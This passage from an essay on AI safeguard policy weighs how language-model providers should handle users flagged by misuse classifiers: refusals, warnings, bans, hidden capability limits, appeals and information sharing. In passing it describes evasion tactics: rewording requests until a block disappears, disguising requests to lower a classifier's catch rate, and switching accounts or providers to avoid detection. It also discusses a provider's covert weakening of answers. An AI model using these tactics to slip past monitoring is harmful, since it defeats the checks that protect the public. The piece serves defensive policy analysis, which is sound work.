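Stopping a car removes most of the danger that the car itself creates, because it can no longer run into anyone. A two-tonne car travelling at 130 km/h has about 1.3 megajoules of kinetic energy and loses all of it by stopping. The stopped car can still block an ambulance or be hit from behind.

A refusal removes nothing comparable, because the user still has the same purpose and can reword the request, open another account or try another company's model. LawAI, a legal research institute, identifies this as a weakness of leaving monitoring to each provider, since a banned user can switch models or use several at once to avoid detection. The invented values therefore leave 800 units of harm possible after a refusal. Language models have no equivalent of a minimal risk condition, because no fallback puts a lasting end to a person's intentions.

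A driver normally wants the car to stop safely and will help if possible, whereas a malicious user of a language model wants the fallback to fail and can learn from every attempt.

If attackers learn to disguise their requests and the classifier's catch rate falls from 90% to 30%, the loss from missed users rises from 100,000 to 700,000. *p* for a flagged user also falls to 0.3%, because far fewer attackers trigger flags while honest users trigger as many as before. A provider that responded by punishing flagged users more harshly would mostly hurt honest users.

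The most dangerous users may be the hardest to detect. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive chemical or biological weapons programmes, whose staff could present their work as ordinary research. A classifier could therefore catch 90% of malicious users and still miss most of those who could do the greatest harm.

A chatbot can usually pause without endangering anyone, but a moving car has to keep steering or braking while it waits for help. Providers of language models can therefore add a check in situations where a car would have to act immediately.

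But some users need help immediately. Brettin and colleagues suggest that driving outside the domain might be justified in an emergency, such as when someone is in imminent danger. A parent whose child has swallowed a pesticide could need an answer that a toxicology classifier would block. A provider can't make a general exception for emergencies, because an attacker could invent one. It can instead give first-aid advice and the number of a poison control centre, which would help the parent right away and be almost useless to a poisoner.

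### Tolerable if the guess is wrong

The poison example suggests that a fallback is safe if its result is tolerable whether or not the provider has guessed the user's purpose correctly. When *p* is 0.9%, more than 99 out of 100 people who experience the fallback are honest, so its effect on them should weigh heavily. A visible switch to a capable but less dangerous model often meets this standard, but a permanent ban based on a single flag does not.

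OpenAI used similar reasoning to explain why it had not reported the Tumbler Ridge user to the police. It said it tries to avoid overenforcement, partly because unannounced police visits can be distressing, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). But the test also has to cover the opposite mistake, treating a dangerous user as harmless. Closing the account and telling nobody was tolerable only if the user posed no serious threat.

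The main objection is that sometimes no response is tolerable for both malicious and honest users. For a request that could help create a pandemic pathogen, a full answer is unacceptable if the user is malicious, while a refusal may block valuable research if the user is honest. A provider then has to choose the less harmful response, which will usually be a refusal. It should still try to reduce the harm to honest researchers, for example by offering verified access. The criterion is most useful when the evidence is weak and a milder response is available.

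### Proportionate to the evidence

A provider should have stronger evidence before using a response that does more harm to legitimate users. OpenAI's account measures range from a warning to temporary suspension to permanent closure, and it says that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself mean permanent closure. For organisations that used GPT-5 through the API, OpenAI said repeated high-risk requests first led to an error and a warning email. If the requests continued beyond a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation lost access to the model. The delay gave an honest company time to identify the customer responsible.

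If the classifier's errors are independent, a second flag raises *p* from 0.9% to about 45%, and suspension becomes the best choice. But if half of the honest users with one flag would get a second because they do the same work every day, *p* rises only to about 1.6%, and the weaker model is still the best choice. A provider should therefore look for different kinds of evidence instead of just counting flags.

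A fallback proportional only to the evidence would be too lenient towards some first attempts. An attacker may need only one dangerous answer, which a system that begins with a warning could provide. The expected-loss calculation avoids this by also counting the harm. A provider can refuse a request for a pathogen on weak evidence while leaving the account open, because the refusal blocks the answer and is much less drastic than a ban.

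OpenAI investigates possible violence in depth only in a limited set of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm. Investigation is a sensible middle step because it can improve the evidence before anyone decides on a ban or a police referral, though it exposes private messages to more people.

### Visible to the user

Users can work around a fallback if they know it has occurred, which was the critics' main point about Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, also feared that the limits would weaken the model's help with the AI side of research into cancer and Alzheimer's disease (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

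The strongest argument for secrecy is that visible safeguards help attackers. If a notice appears after every blocked request, an attacker can keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said it originally kept its safeguards secret because making visible ones robust against such probing takes time. It said hidden safeguards could be narrower, so they could be ready sooner and produce very few false positives.

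The argument has some merit, but secrecy protects less than it seems to. A skilled attacker can test whether the code works or compare the answer with another model's. An honest user who trusts the answer is less likely to check it, so secretly weakening an answer may deceive honest users more often than attackers.

Secrecy also makes each false positive more harmful. Suppose a visible switch affects 9,999 honest users and causes each 1 unit of harm, for a total of about 10,000. Hiding the fallback cuts the number affected to 500, but each wastes days on a deliberately weakened answer. If that counts as 50 units of harm, the total is 25,000. Secrecy would be preferable if the hidden fallback affected fewer than 200 honest users, but outsiders could not confirm this.

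A provider can announce the fallback without revealing exactly what triggered it. It can also make probing expensive, which is Anthropic's stated reason for charging for some blocked requests. Exempting a user's first few blocked requests would be fairer, since honest users are charged too.

An exception is reasonable for a police referral, because telling a suspect about it could lead them to destroy evidence or act sooner. Since the suspect cannot appeal, someone who did not make the decision should review it. The exception does not justify giving a user a deliberately bad answer.

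### Reversible and open to appeal

A false positive usually does less harm if the user can undo the fallback. Driving has a related safeguard. Brettin and colleagues note that German rules for driverless vehicles require a remote operator to assess the situation after a vehicle stops itself in a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Reversing a decision does not always reverse its effects. A researcher who regains access after a week may already have missed a deadline, and restarting a stopped robotaxi does not undo the delay to an ambulance. Reversal also helps malicious users. If the fallback protects against a serious harm, restoring access with one click makes sense only when the safeguards stay active, as they do when someone returns to Fable.

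An appeal lets a person correct the inference. OpenAI's users can ask for a review of a warning, suspension or closure, but they need to know what to contest. In an unverified account on OpenAI's developer forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a user reports receiving a hacking warning about a day after using Codex to help migrate data between their own systems. The user says they explained the project in an appeal, but the reply did not identify the prompt that had triggered the warning.

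Naming the conversation and the relevant rule would help an honest user respond. An attacker would also learn something about the classifier, though usually much less than from repeated testing. The larger problem is that an appeal is another piece of text, and a malicious user can lie in it. A reviewer who rereads the same messages may also make the same guess. An appeal is more informative if the user can provide new evidence, such as a contract for a security test or proof that they control the server in question.

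Appeals also take time to review. Suppose the provider suspends all 10,089 flagged users, 5% of the 9,999 honest ones appeal, and each appeal takes 20 minutes. One person would need about a month to review the resulting 500 appeals, or nearly two years if every honest user appealed. Human review of appeals is therefore practical for rare and serious measures. For common, mild measures such as a model switch, letting users reverse the fallback themselves is better.

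### Without merely moving the risk

A fallback may protect the provider while leaving someone else in danger. Waymo's cars waited instead of entering junctions they were uncertain about, but they blocked emergency crews. Similarly, a banned attacker can move to another company. A provider should consider whether the danger continues or moves elsewhere after its service stops.

This criterion should not make a provider responsible for everything a banned user does afterwards. Moving an attacker to a weaker tool or slowing them down can still reduce total harm. A provider also should not give out dangerous instructions merely because another provider might. But it should not count all the harm its own model would have caused as prevented, because some of that harm may now happen elsewhere.

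Sharing information could reduce this displacement. LawAI argues for central reporting systems that alert other developers to attempted misuse and suspicious patterns as well as successful attacks. It notes that providers already have legal ways to share critical threat information with the authorities, but no clear obligation to do so. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the warning signs were spread across several services. CityNews describes disturbing posts on other websites and a Roblox account that was banned over a game simulating a shooting spree.

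Shared reports would also spread mistakes. If the provider in the example reported every flagged user to its competitors, its list would contain 90 malicious people and 9,999 honest ones. A false positive at one company could then lock someone out of all of them, and the other companies could mistake a repeated report for independent evidence. Providers should therefore share names only after careful human review. They can share descriptions of attack methods much more freely, because another company can use a description to improve its classifier without accusing anyone.
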